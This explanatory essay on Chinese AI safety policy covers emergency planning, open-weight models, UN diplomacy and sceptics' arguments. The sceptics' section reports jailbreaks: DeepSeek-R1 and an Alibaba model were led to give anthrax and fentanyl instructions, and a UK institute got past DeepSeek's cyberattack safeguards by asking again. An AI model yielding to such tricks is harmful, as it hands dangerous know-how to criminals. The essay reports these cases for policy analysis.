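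The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend the development of AI that could threaten human survival. But that power would come after a general AI law, which the legislature has not treated as urgent. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that safety had risen much higher on the leadership's agenda, but that leaders "haven't made up their mind" about it.

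### Growth, open models and the Global South

When concern about frontier risk emerged, Chinese AI policy already had other priorities. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes that policy since 2017 as alternating between growth and control as the leadership's view of the economy and of China's technical position changes. Scientists who warn of catastrophe are therefore likely to find officials more receptive in some years than in others, regardless of the evidence.

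Open models are the hardest part of the agenda to reconcile with safety, because developers cannot recall them once they are released. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* traces "open source and openness", the phrase Xi used in Shanghai in July 2026, back to the 2017 AI plan. Two days after his speech, Alibaba announced that its next Qwen model would be open, although the previous one was closed. About 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese originals, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. This gives Beijing influence abroad that it would lose by restricting releases.

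Developing countries stayed on the agenda too. China sponsored a UN resolution on helping countries build up their AI in July 2024, presented an action plan that September and launched a "Group of Friends" in December. It held a workshop in Beijing in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, which found few details on how the plans would work.

In November 2025, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge colleague from his earlier work on AI ethics, led a report by about 40 experts for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. The experts warned of risks to "even human survival" and proposed joint limits on AI in weapons-related fields, shared early warning, and emergency procedures that could halt a model's release. They also complained that only a few countries take part in cross-border tests of frontier models, and wanted the UN to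 include more. Much of China's ethics diplomacy had also been about representation, but this complaint concerned extreme risk. The official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions hardly mentioned AI.

### The sceptics' case

Some critics think Chinese talk about AI safety is not backed by action. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments "low" in an article quoted by Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. In late 2025, China Media Project staff got DeepSeek-R1 and an Alibaba model to give instructions for making anthrax and fentanyl, with a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI closed their accounts after a single attempt.

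In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Brian Tse of Concordia AI replies to critics that it is flawed logic to say America need not care about AI safety because China doesn't. Logogram thinks it very unlikely that Chinese scientists speak mainly to deceive foreigners, though some may want a place among the world's far-sighted thinkers, especially those who came to the subject late and say little of substance. This is a good defence of the scientists, many of whom worried about AI safety before it was fashionable. It does not answer China Media Project, because the scientists' sincerity does not change the filters that companies use.

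Others accept that Beijing is interested in talks but suspect its motives. An expert told Axios (*Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, 2026) that China had used the talks under Biden mainly "to gather information about the United States" and had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge. The expert suggested watching whether technical experts take part, which is a fair test of both governments.

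Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks Beijing does take AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for American laboratories to slow frontier AI development, but he also wanted to keep the American lead as large as possible. China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Beijing could believe in the danger and still refuse a remedy that keeps China in second place. Schaefer also expects that China would respond to a major AI accident as it did to COVID-19, by closing itself off rather than sharing what had happened.

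A harsher objection treats Chinese AI as the danger. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls China's advanced systems "a serious and growing threat" to the United States. It counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful models that anyone can download. On this view, helping Chinese laboratories with safety could strengthen a rival.

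In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, GovAI researcher Zilan Qian argues that many claims of a Chinese lead mistake ambitions for achievements, and that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. But a model months behind the best can still help a criminal. ASPI reports that Britain's AI safety institute got past DeepSeek's safeguards on cyberattacks simply by asking again. That is a stronger reason for alarm than any ranking. It is also a reason to want more Chinese safety work, since DeepSeek's own engineers are best placed to fix the safeguards before the next release.
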